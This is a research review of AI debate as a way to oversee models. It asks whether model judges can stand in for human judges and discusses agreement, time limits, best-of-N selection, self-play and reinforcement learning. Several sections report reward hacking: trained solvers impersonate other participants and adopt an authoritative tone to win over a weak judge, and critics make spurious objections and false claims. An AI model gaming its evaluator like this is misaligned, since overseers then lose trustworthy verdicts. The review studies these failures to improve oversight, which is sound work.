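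Allowing for accuracy makes the debate result look worse for personas. People were right in 70.1% of debates and GPT-4o without a persona in 69.8%. Independent errors would then give 58% agreement, so the observed 67.9% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.24 when verdicts are coded as right or wrong. With a persona, GPT-4o was right in 77.3% of debates if the debaters didn't know the persona and 78.5% if they did. Independent errors would now give 61% agreement, and the observed 66.1% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.12 or 0.13. (These values are approximate, since they combine separately reported averages.)

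The persona made GPT-4o more accurate but not more like the people it was imitating. Rahman and colleagues treat the higher accuracy as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced models. For judge transfer, however, it indicates poor imitation, because a faithful copy of people who are right 70% of the time should also be right about 70%.

The agreement figures also don't come from a strict comparison on identical text. Rahman and colleagues describe the interventions as identical, but the model asked its own questions, so it presumably read different arguments. No two people judged the same transcript either, so there is no rate of agreement between humans to compare with the 67.9%. Some of the disagreement must come from differences between the sessions, and a second person might have agreed with the first no more often than GPT-4o did.

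Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims to see whether the results extended beyond COVID-19, but they used only model judges. The climate results therefore provide no evidence on whether personas match people with different views on climate.

Khan and colleagues had a different outcome when they tried to make a model reason like human judges. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' debates between people. Training it to give the correct answer made it more accurate, while training it to reproduce the human judges' written reasoning made it less accurate. In both experiments, accuracy is a poor guide to how well the model imitated people. Khan and colleagues didn't measure agreement, so the less accurate version might still have matched the human judges more closely.

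### What happens when judges have little time

The time people spent on each verdict varied greatly between studies. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements, which gives an estimated average of at least nine minutes each, including the time spent writing explanations.

| Study | What the judge had | Time per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Story, quotes and one argument per side | Median 57 seconds, limit 90 seconds |
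| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn pilot | Quotes and arguments, then rebuttals | Median 73 seconds, then 56 more, no limit |
| Khan and colleagues | Three-round debate or consultancy | Roughly 9 minutes on average |
| Rahman and colleagues | Three-round interactive session | About 11 minutes on average |

In the single-turn study, adding arguments to the story and quotes didn't make workers more accurate. Depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer, workers were right 63% to 70% of the time with only the story, 72% to 74% with the story and quotes, and 68% to 72% when they also had the arguments.

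The timings suggest that many workers barely read the arguments. Median time rose only from 54 seconds to 57 when the arguments were present, though two arguments of up to 500 characters each can take more than half a minute to read. In a later survey of 91 workers, 51 reported using the arguments, while 21 distrusted them and ignored them from the start or gave up on them partway through. A worker's verdict could therefore be based on the quotes alone. A model given the same page would have processed all the arguments, so a disagreement between the two might only mean that the worker had skipped some of the text.

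Parrish and colleagues also varied the time limit in a pilot with a separate group of workers. They set it at 60 seconds in the first round, 60 for half of the questions and 90 for the rest in the second, and either 90 or 120 in the third. Accuracy barely changed and was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. Any benefit from extra time appeared mainly when workers had to search the story without quotes or arguments.

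This suggests that a slightly longer limit wouldn't have changed the main result, but time may still matter. The limits applied to different questions, so the pilot doesn't show whether anyone would judge the same arguments differently with more time. Two minutes may also be too little to change how people approach a story of about 5,000 words. In the main experiment, workers who spent longer on average weren't more accurate, but this compares different people, and those who took longer didn't necessarily read more carefully.

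The two-turn study gave judges five minutes per judgement, a limit based on how long the better judges had taken in the pilot. Judges saw the story and quotes, either with or without the arguments, and could abstain. When they didn't abstain, they were right about 81% of the time without the arguments and 78% with them, both before and after reading the rebuttals. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

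These judges were more accurate than the crowd workers, but the longer time limit may not be the reason. Parrish and colleagues had also selected better judges and let them abstain on difficult questions. Accuracy was higher even without the arguments, so the rebuttals can't explain the whole improvement.

Payment also changed the verdicts. At first, judges earned more by abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure. When the researchers raised that threshold to 75%, abstentions on the first judgement with arguments rose from 7% to 26%. If a study counts abstentions as disagreements with a model that always picks an answer, a change in the bonus could lower agreement by almost 20 points. Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't abstain, so they would have expressed the same uncertainty as low-confidence verdicts.

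QuALITY includes a much larger contrast in reading time, between readers with 45 seconds and readers with no limit. Both groups had the same text, so this is the clearest evidence that time can reverse people's answers. But the contrast is partly due to selection, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong and all of the untimed readers got right. On QuALITY's broader hard subset, readers with access to the text were right 89% of the time, not 100%. They were also reading a story, which takes much longer than reading a short debate about it.

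Khan and colleagues report that judges in Michael and colleagues' interactive debates sometimes limited their own reading by stopping too early. This was one reason Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds.

Hurried verdicts also cause problems when models learn from them. Rahman and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a study whose evaluators had limited time, to support the claim that training on human feedback can reward outputs that look good but mislead. That finding is about what models learn from training, and it doesn't establish how the same person's verdict on one debate would change with more time.

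None of these experiments varied the time limit while holding a debate transcript fixed, so any effect of reading time on human–model agreement must be inferred. Extra time would probably change little for careful judges. Inattention contributed to about 3 wrong verdicts in every 100 of Khan and colleagues' debates. If more time had prevented all of these errors, human accuracy would have risen from 88% to 91%, and expected agreement with a model that is right in 76% of debates would have risen by only about 1.5 percentage points, assuming human and model errors are independent.

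Reading in a hurry could have a larger effect. If it lowered human accuracy from 88% to 70%, expected agreement with the same model would fall from 70% to 60%. But hurried people might rely more on superficial cues, such as which side wrote more. If the model relied on the same cues, agreement could rise while both judges became less reliable.

### Longer arguments

People show a small preference for longer arguments. In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues found that every ten extra words in an argument made workers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, compared with workers who saw only the story. Each extra quote added 4.2 points. Correct arguments weren't significantly longer than incorrect ones, so favouring longer arguments wouldn't have helped the workers. Khan and colleagues' model judges also favoured longer arguments, so some human–model agreement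 could come from a shared bias when one debater writes more than the other.

Lengthening both sides' arguments adds reading without favouring either answer. In November 2023, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words, in a trial with 32 questions and 578 human judgements. Over three rounds, the shorter debates totalled about 500 to 650 words and the longer ones about 1,800 to 2,100. Human accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% in all of their experiments, so accuracy at the two lengths can't have differed by more than about six points.

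Tripling the length therefore didn't overwhelm these judges. But they were trained, well paid and had no 90-second limit, and crowd workers might have skipped much of the longer version. The trial also can't separate the effect of reading time from that of content, since longer arguments take longer to read and contain more quotes and claims.

Arnesen and colleagues varied how much judges read by training a separate debater for one-turn debates. Judges were about equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates. This fits the idea that a few well-chosen quotes are usually enough to decide the question, at least for stories, but the verdicts on individual questions could again differ even when overall accuracy is equal.

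### A time limit for a model

A language model processes the whole transcript before it writes its first word, so it can't save time by skipping a paragraph, as a person with a deadline might.

Developers can instead set a reasoning budget, which limits how much reasoning the model writes before its verdict. A model with a small budget resembles a person who has read everything but must answer at once. To imitate someone who skips text, a researcher would have to shorten the transcript, for example by keeping only the quotes or the first round. The two changes could have quite different effects. A small budget might leave the model too little reasoning to work out what the decisive quote implies, while a shortened transcript might omit the quote.

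Model judges seem to lose little accuracy when the debate is shortened. Khan and colleagues found that theirs were most accurate after only one or two rounds. A one-round transcript might therefore leave a model's verdict unchanged but be too short for people, who didn't usually decide that early, so shortening the transcript would be a poor way to imitate a human time limit.

It is also unclear whether a larger reasoning budget would bring a model closer to people. In Sternlicht and colleagues' study of speeches, asking for explanations helped most of the larger models only slightly, and the reasoning model o3 matched the human ranking poorly. More reasoning may correct mistakes that people still make, so a model with a large budget could judge better but predict a hurried person's verdict less accurately.

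A researcher could try to find the budget at which the model is as accurate as people are under a particular time limit, but equal accuracy wouldn't be enough to show that their verdicts agree. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o without a persona was almost exactly as accurate as the human judges but gave a different answer about a third of the time.

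## Does agreement hold after debaters are trained against the model judge?

Agreement between human and model judges depends on the transcripts they read, and training debaters against the model judge changes those transcripts. Arguments that win the model's verdict become more common, whatever the reason they win. Some win because they contain better evidence, which should also persuade people, but others win because of a bias in the model judge, such as a preference for longer arguments, that people may share only weakly or not at all. A human and a model that agreed on 80% of debates before training could therefore agree on far fewer afterwards, even though neither judge has changed.

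### How approval can rise while agreement falls

Suppose a debater argues against a fixed opponent of equal skill. On ordinary transcripts, the human and the model each pick the debater half the time, and they agree on 80%. A few of the debater's arguments have a feature that the model favours and the human ignores. When the feature is present, the model picks the debater 90% of the time, the human still picks it 50% of the time, and their verdicts are unrelated. They then agree on 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50% of transcripts. Training on the model's verdicts makes the feature more common:

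| Transcripts with the feature | Model picks the debater | Human picks the debater | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 74% | 50% | 62% |
| 100% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A developer who looked only at the model's verdicts would think the debater kept improving, even though it hadn't improved at all with the human judge.

Training can also leave agreement intact. Suppose debaters learn to present a decisive quote, and each judge picks the debater who presents it 90% of the time. The judges would then agree on at least 80% of transcripts. A trick that fooled both judges equally often would produce the same agreement, so high agreement after training doesn't prove that the debaters have become more honest. People can be fooled in this way, as Wen and colleagues found with models trained on an imperfect reward. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, people's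 approval and their rate of accepting wrong outputs rose much less.

In self-play, where a debater trains against a copy of itself, the win rate is always 50%. If both copies adopt the feature in the example, the model's verdict may come to depend on which copy uses it more effectively, and agreement with the human could fall without changing the win rate. This would show up only in debates between the current debater and earlier versions.

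### Choosing the best of 16 arguments

The mildest form of optimisation is best-of-*N*, which selects among a debater's arguments without changing the debater. In the main human trial of Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments and also served as the preference model, which chose the best of 16 without seeing the story. People who judged the transcripts were right in 88% of debates.

Selection on this scale doesn't seem to have made debates much harder for people to judge. In Khan and colleagues' first trial, in November 2023, the debaters used no selection, and in the second they used the best of four arguments. Human accuracy in static debate stayed within a six-point range across the trials. The debater models, instructions and questions also changed between trials, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The researchers didn't report how often people and GPT-4-Turbo gave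 the same verdict at each level of selection.

A simple example shows why mild selection may improve arguments by human standards as well as the model judge's. Suppose the preference model's score for an argument is the sum of two unrelated parts, one reflecting qualities that people also value and the other reflecting the model's own quirks. Both parts follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 arguments will score about 2.5 points above average, and half of that gain comes from each part. The chosen argument is therefore also better by human standards, though by less than its score suggests.

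The benefit should be smaller when the preference model and the judge have different quirks. Khan and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4-Base, an untuned version of GPT-4, choose the arguments while GPT-4-Turbo judged. Accuracy was lower than when GPT-4-Turbo did both jobs, and it rose less as the debaters became more skilled. The researchers attributed this to the models' different preferences and matched the preference model to the judge from then on. But GPT-4-Base also had a strong position bias, so it may simply have been worse at recognising good arguments.

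When GPT-4-Turbo selects the arguments and a person judges them, the person is a mismatched judge in the same sense. Experiments that use GPT-4-Turbo both to select arguments and to judge them may therefore overstate how much selection helps people. But the mismatch can't be too damaging, at least with only four arguments to choose from, because accuracy was within the usual range in one of the human trials where GPT-4-Base chose the arguments.

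Consultancy gives more reason for concern. Compared with judging without a transcript, debate improved human and model accuracy equally, but consultancy improved human accuracy by 18 points and model accuracy by only six. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge also fell as the consultants chose from more arguments, because selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. With no opponent to object, the preference model may have picked arguments that exploited weaknesses it shared with the judge. But Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sided with even untrained consultants 72% of the time, so selection doesn't explain all of its low accuracy.

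The research group Arcadia Alignment tested selection on newer models in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed solutions to programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles, and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, judged them. When the researchers selected solutions for the judge's approval, accuracy on the puzzles rose by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the judge accepted more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Showing the judge a criticism of each programming solution lowered the acceptance rate and raised accuracy. Selecting the most effective criticisms made no detectable further difference. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and no people judged the transcripts.

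Choosing the best of *N* arguments can also make any given argument at most *N* times as common. If one argument in 10,000 contains a trick that always works on the judge, choosing the best of 16 will produce it at most 16 times in 10,000. Training has no such limit, since each update can make the trick more likely. Arcadia Alignment notes that its method can't show whether a model would learn a trick on some questions and then use it on all of them.

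### Self-play training

Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, to win two-turn debates about hidden stories. On each of the debater's turns, they sampled two speeches and continued the debate from each. They averaged the judge's final confidence over each speech's continuations and trained the debater to prefer the speech that led to higher confidence.

The strength of this preference follows from their training formula. If speech 1 leads to an expected confidence of *r*₁ and speech 2 to *r*₂, training aims to multiply the odds of producing speech 1 rather than speech 2 by

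exp(γ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β).

Here γ sets how strongly the debater responds to the judge's confidence, and β limits how far it moves from its starting behaviour. The debate runs used γ = 7 and β = 0.5. Ignoring a small extra term in the formula, the target factor is therefore about 4 for a confidence advantage of 10 percentage points and about 67 for an advantage of 30 points. The factor is the same whether the added confidence comes from a better quote or from a quirk of the judge.

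In this experiment, the judge seems to have rewarded mostly useful changes. The fully trained debater beat the version from before self-play in 82.5% of debates, and the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debater. The trained debater also quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. The extra quotes should appeal to people, since most of the human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' questionnaire said they relied mainly on quotes.

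Training had a different effect on consultants. The judge accepted their answers 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate. Trained consultants quoted about 70% fewer words, a barely significant change, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first. Their success carried over less well to an untrained GPT-4o judge than the debaters' did.

Arnesen and colleagues used model judges, so their results don't show whether people would have agreed with the verdicts. Their main judge was trained on human verdicts, but only on transcripts by people and GPT-4 models, not by the new debaters or consultants. The consultants defended the correct answer half the time, so the 36% acceptance rate suggests that this gap matters. The researchers suspect that the judge was reacting either to the consultants' lower skill or to an unfamiliar kind of transcript. A judge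 trained to match human verdicts on one debater's arguments may therefore match them less well on another's, even before any debater has learned to exploit it.

### Reinforcement learning against a fixed judge

The problem was clear under much stronger optimisation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed throughout. It judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts in the solver's favour. A separate program compared the final answers with an answer key, but training didn't use the results.

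With no opposing debater, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The solver had learned to write persuasively instead of solving the problem. It adopted an authoritative tone and passed off some of its own text as another participant's. About 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

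Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with whether the answers are correct. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Without debate, the coefficient fell steadily.

A person who could check the mathematics would have disagreed with this judge more and more often. Other people might have noticed the impersonation and distrusted the solution, or they might have believed it because of its confident tone. We can't tell, because no people judged these transcripts, and the coefficient measures only the judge's agreement with the answer key.

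In the debate version, a second participant criticised each solution before the judge decided. The same model played solver and critic, and any reward the solver lost went to the critic. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak instead of collapsing. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, slightly above the 72.6% reached without debate but below the 77.3% reached when the answer key supplied the reward.

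Slower training may explain part of the delay. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But slower training doesn't easily explain the higher peak, or why accuracy stayed up after levelling off about 40% of the way through training, when there was still plenty of time for it to collapse.

Debate also created a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even then, the critic learned to complain about ambiguous wording as well as point out real gaps. In most runs the researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode this instruction. When they weakened the judge, the critic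 began making emphatic false claims, which often worked.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also used reinforcement learning with a weaker model judge, on mathematics problems. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. A solver can evidently improve while the verdicts on its solutions become less trustworthy, which may be acceptable to a developer who wants only the solver, but not to one who also plans to rely on the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its problems before training, which led the researchers to limit how much it could reason. Both studies used only model judges.

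The strength of optimisation may also explain why two findings about the critic seem to conflict. Arcadia Alignment found that an unoptimised critic was enough to counteract selection. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than no critic. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but a solver in training has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Good human–model agreement on best-of-16 transcripts would therefore be weak evidence of agreement after thousands of training updates.

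### When to measure agreement again

Agreement measured before training applies only to the debaters as they were then. Developers need at least one more measurement on the final debaters if they plan to rely on the model judge's verdicts or rankings. Waiting until the end to measure again is risky, though. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, even a check halfway through training would have come long after impersonation had spread to most solutions, and all the training in between would have used a corrupted reward.

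Developers can time the next check better by estimating how far the debater has moved from the last version that people judged than by counting training steps. Kenton and colleagues found that exploitation set in sooner with a weaker judge or a smaller set of problems, so the number of steps is a poor guide. To estimate how far the debater has moved, developers can have the two versions debate each other before the model judge. They might, for example, collect new human verdicts whenever the current version wins 60% of these debates, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 70 points. The 82.5% win rate in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment corresponds to about 270 points, so this rule would have required three or four checks during training. The 60% threshold is arbitrary, and a cautious developer would choose a lower one early on, when nobody yet knows how quickly agreement changes.

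Some warning signs should prompt an earlier check. The clearest is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy on questions with known answers stalls or falls. Others are a sudden change in the length or style of the arguments and, for judges that explain their verdicts, much shorter explanations. These signs can't replace human verdicts, because a debater may find arguments that persuade the model but not people, with no drop in accuracy.

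Changing the debate format also requires measuring agreement again, because a different word limit or an added rebuttal changes which arguments succeed. Retraining the judge on new human verdicts requires it too, because retraining may restore agreement for a while but gives the debaters a new judge to exploit.

Each check needs new transcripts. At least two people should judge each one, because training may make debates harder for people to judge too. Suppose human–model agreement falls from 80% to 70% during training. If agreement between humans has fallen from 82% to 72% on the same transcripts, the debates have probably become harder for everyone to judge. If humans still agree with each other on 82%, the debaters have more likely learned to persuade the model in ways that don't work on people.

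## Can a second model judge stand in for human judges?

Repeatedly checking results with human judges is expensive, so developers can first try a cheaper test. They develop debaters against one model judge, A, and then have a different model, B, judge the same transcripts. If the debaters are less persuasive with B, developers can treat the drop in persuasiveness as a forecast of the drop with human judges. The test measures cross-model judge generalisation, or whether results obtained with one model judge hold with another.

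The debaters were not optimised for B or for human judges, so an argument that wins only because of some peculiarity of A should fail with both. If B shares that peculiarity, its verdict will wrongly predict the human one.

### Why passing means less than failing

Suppose a trained debater beats its earlier version in 75% of debates with A as judge. The 25 points above an even split have three sources, and for simplicity they add up:

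| Source of the gain | Judge A | Judge B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better evidence | +15 | +15 | +15 |
| A weakness that A and B share | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| A peculiarity of A | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Win rate | 75% | 71% | 65% |

The loss is 4 points with B and 10 with people. The test detects A's peculiarity but misses the weakness A and B share, so it underestimates the loss with people. If the whole gain came from shared weaknesses, the debater would win 75% of debates with either model as judge and 50% with people, and the test would show no loss.

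A loss with B is better evidence of a problem, but it can be a false alarm, because B may be too weak to follow a good argument. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds, so a debater that had learned to make better third-round rebuttals might do worse with that judge but better with people.

Chance can also produce a loss. If a developer tries 20 debaters and keeps the one with the highest win rate under A, luck has probably inflated that win rate, and the debater will tend to do worse with any other judge. Having both A and B judge transcripts that weren't used to choose the debater removes this effect.

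### Rejudged debates

Khan and colleagues ran a version of this test on their tournament of 20 debaters. GPT-4-Turbo judged the matches and also chose the arguments for the best-of-*N* debaters. The researchers then had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same transcripts.

The main result, that debaters with higher Elo ratings led to more accurate verdicts, held under all three judges. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge throughout, and its verdicts produced the widest range of debater ratings.

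The rankings were similar overall. Spearman's correlation, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.97 between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 and 0.94 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. But some debaters moved several places:

| Debater | Rank with GPT-4-Turbo | Rank with Claude 2.1 | Rank with GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
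| Claude 2.1, best-of-8 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 with critiques | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, critiques only | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | 16 | 16 | 14 |

The correlations are high largely because the debaters vary widely in skill. Every judge put the same three versions of GPT-4-Turbo at the top and the same four versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo at the bottom. Among the eight debaters that GPT-4-Turbo ranked fourth to eleventh, its correlation with Claude 2.1 is only 0.55, and with GPT-3.5-Turbo only 0.29. Correlations usually fall when debaters are closer in skill, but developers often have to choose between debaters about this close.

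Khan and colleagues think Claude's best-of-*N* versions dropped because GPT-4-Turbo had chosen arguments to suit its own preferences, which the other judges didn't share. The test should detect this kind of loss. The explanation is plausible but doesn't obviously fit every debater. GPT-4-Turbo also chose the arguments for the best-of-16 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which rose two places under one of the new judges, though it had little room to fall because only weaker versions of the same model ranked below it. The researchers found no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built from their own base model, and Claude 2.1 even ranked Claude's best-of-*N* versions lower than GPT-4-Turbo did.

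Three of the debaters in the table also faced human judges. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was the most persuasive of the three to people, and every model judge ranked it first or second. The other two, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, had very similar results with people. When models judged, GPT-4-Turbo ranked these two seven places apart, Claude 2.1 ranked them five places apart, and GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked them next to each other. Rejudging with a second model would therefore have given some warning that the gap might not hold with people. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only one pair of debaters, and they never argued against each other before human judges.

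In Arnesen and colleagues' study, the verdicts of a second judge, GPT-4o, also gave reason to be wary of the consultants. Their success with the original judge carried over to GPT-4o less well than the debaters' did, and training them hadn't made the original judge more accurate.

More recent model judges appear to agree closely in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025). The system, DeepDebater, writes complete speeches for American policy debate, a competitive school and college format that relies heavily on quoted evidence. It debated human-written opening cases in 20 simulated debates, and three models judged the transcripts.

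| Judge | DeepDebater's win rate | Cohen's kappa with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 85% | – |
| Claude | 80% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 0.89 |

These figures can't come from one verdict per judge on each debate. With 20 debates, each verdict changes the win rate by five points, so 83% is impossible. If Gemini had picked DeepDebater 17 times and Claude 16 times, the two highest possible kappas would be 0.83, with one disagreement, and 0.48, with three, so kappa couldn't be 0.75. The judges may have read each debate more than once.

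The sample is too small and one-sided to show how well judge B works as a forecast. The five-point difference between Gemini and Claude amounts to one debate. With win rates of 85% and 80%, two judges whose verdicts were independent would be expected to agree on 71% of debates, and Gemini ruled against DeepDebater in only about three. DeepDebater also runs on GPT-4.1-mini, which belongs to the same family as one of the judges.

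Roush and colleagues did not have people judge these 20 debates. Five experienced debate coaches rated separate arguments and gave DeepDebater's an average quality score of 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for human-written ones. These ratings suggest that DeepDebater writes good arguments, but they don't show whether the coaches would have picked the same winners as the models.

### Errors that models share

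Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence that a verdict is right if models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In the largest dataset, with 349 models, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, and a shared architecture added about 8 points. More accurate models also shared more of their errors.

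Judge B should therefore come from a different developer than judge A, which reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The models' errors were more similar in the more accurate groups.

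Their measure extends error consistency, the version of kappa that codes verdicts as right or wrong, by distinguishing between different wrong answers and using the models' probabilities. For each question, it uses the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. If one judge gives answer A a probability of 49% and another gives it 51%, their verdicts are opposite, but on this measure they agree about half the time, which better reflects how similar they are. With two possible answers and plain verdicts, the measure is identical to error consistency, so researchers can apply it directly to debate judges. How often two judges choose the same answer when both are wrong would be useless there, because with only two answers it is always 100%.

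Goel and colleagues also found that judge models favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate when the questions were multiple choice, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

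Judge B could show this favouritism in a debate experiment if it resembles the model that writes the arguments. Khan and colleagues' tournament showed no clear sign of it, but their judges weighed arguments about a story they hadn't read, while Goel and colleagues' judges relied on their own knowledge. To be safe, developers can choose a B that is unrelated to both A and the debaters. Goel and colleagues leave debate to future work, so how far their results apply to it remains open.

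Passing B's test is weaker evidence that a debater is sound when B is more similar to A. Suppose 40% of trained debaters exploit a weakness in A that people don't share, and B raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. If B shares the weakness in 20% of the cases where debaters exploit it, a debater that passes has a 13% chance of exploiting it. If B shares it in 70% of those cases, the chance is 34%, not much below the original 40%. A failed test is still informative in the second case, since 67% of the debaters that fail would be exploiting the weakness.

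Adding more model judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, a majority vote of 15 judges who were each right 80% of the time would be right more than 99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. These questions test knowledge, and models may share fewer errors when they judge debates about a text they haven't seen.

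### When the judges agree and the annotators don't

*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) shows how misleading agreement between models can be. It analyses a 2025 competition in which eight systems each wrote five debate replies on 100 topics. Official annotators marked whether each reply met four standards from the philosopher Paul Grice: Quantity (enough information and no more), Quality (truth and support), Relation (relevance) and Manner (clarity). Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, released between May 2024 and May 2025, scored replies on the same standards. Both the annotators and the models judged single replies, not who won a debate.

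The six models' scores were strongly correlated, especially within families. The average correlation was 0.84 between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.77 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Judges based on a much smaller Llama model had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.27 with the six, and 0.15 to 0.29 with one another. These judges were more independent but also weaker, and much of their independence may be noise. A developer choosing judge B may face the same trade-off between ability and independence.

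All six models misjudged one exchange in the same way. The user argued that the Earth isn't flat, and the system was supposed to argue back. Instead it agreed and offered more evidence that the Earth is round. The official annotators marked the reply as failing all four standards, while all six models marked it as meeting them.

Miyaguchi and Johnston also tried to estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, without using the official marks. Suppose three equally accurate judges make independent errors, and each pair agrees on 90% of yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy *a* then satisfies (2*a* − 1)² = 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80, so *a* is about 95%. But if the judges share mistakes, the same 90% agreement could come from three judges who are each right only 60% of the time, and the calculation would still put their accuracy at about 95%.

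The estimates predicted the judges' official scores poorly, with rank correlations ranging from 0.01 for Manner to 0.50 for Relation. When the statistical model accounted for which judges were related, the correlations rose only slightly, to between 0.08 and 0.58.

Quality showed the largest gap. According to the official marks, about 24% of all replies met this standard. Among the replies that each of the six models approved, only 15% to 18% did, so choosing replies at random would have worked better. One likely reason is the organisers' simple baseline system. All of its replies passed Quality, compared with 2% to 31% of those from the six systems built on the same models as the judges. The model judges nevertheless gave these six systems higher average scores than the baseline. A second model judge would have shared the first one's preference, so adding it would not have revealed that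 the annotators disagreed.

### The factor-of-two limit

Even if model judges can't replace human verdicts, they might still help researchers learn more from a small number of them. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people prefer a new debater to an old one. A model judges 10,000 transcripts and picks the new debater in 70% of them. On another 200 transcripts, which people also judge, the model picks the new debater 72% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The model overestimates the human win rate by 12 percentage points on these, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%.

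Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much such corrections can save. The best method gives the model's verdicts more or less weight depending on how closely they follow the human ones. Even with unlimited model verdicts, each human verdict is then worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

human verdicts without the model's help, where ρ is the correlation between the human and model verdicts. The limit applies to any method that gives an unbiased estimate from yes-or-no verdicts and treats the transcripts themselves as a black box. Further model verdicts don't help beyond this point, because the researcher still has to estimate the model's error from the human sample.

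Dorner and colleagues then proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is weaker than the model it evaluates, so the gain is at most a factor of two. A judge counts as weaker if it agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. For example, if a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and its judge is right on 85%, using the judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed for the same precision.

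A weak judge has trouble recognising the mistakes of a strong model. When the model is right 90% of the time and the judge 85%, many of the answers that the judge rejects are correct. This can even reverse a ranking. If several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, the judge marks all their other correct answers as wrong, and the best model receives the lowest score.

The factor of two doesn't automatically apply to a debater's win rate. A debater might win 55% of its debates with people while the model judge agrees with people on 80% of them, so the agreement is higher than the score and the condition fails. The general formula still applies. If both judges pick each debater half the time, ρ is twice the agreement minus one:

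| Human–model agreement | ρ | Most that one human verdict can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 5.3 |

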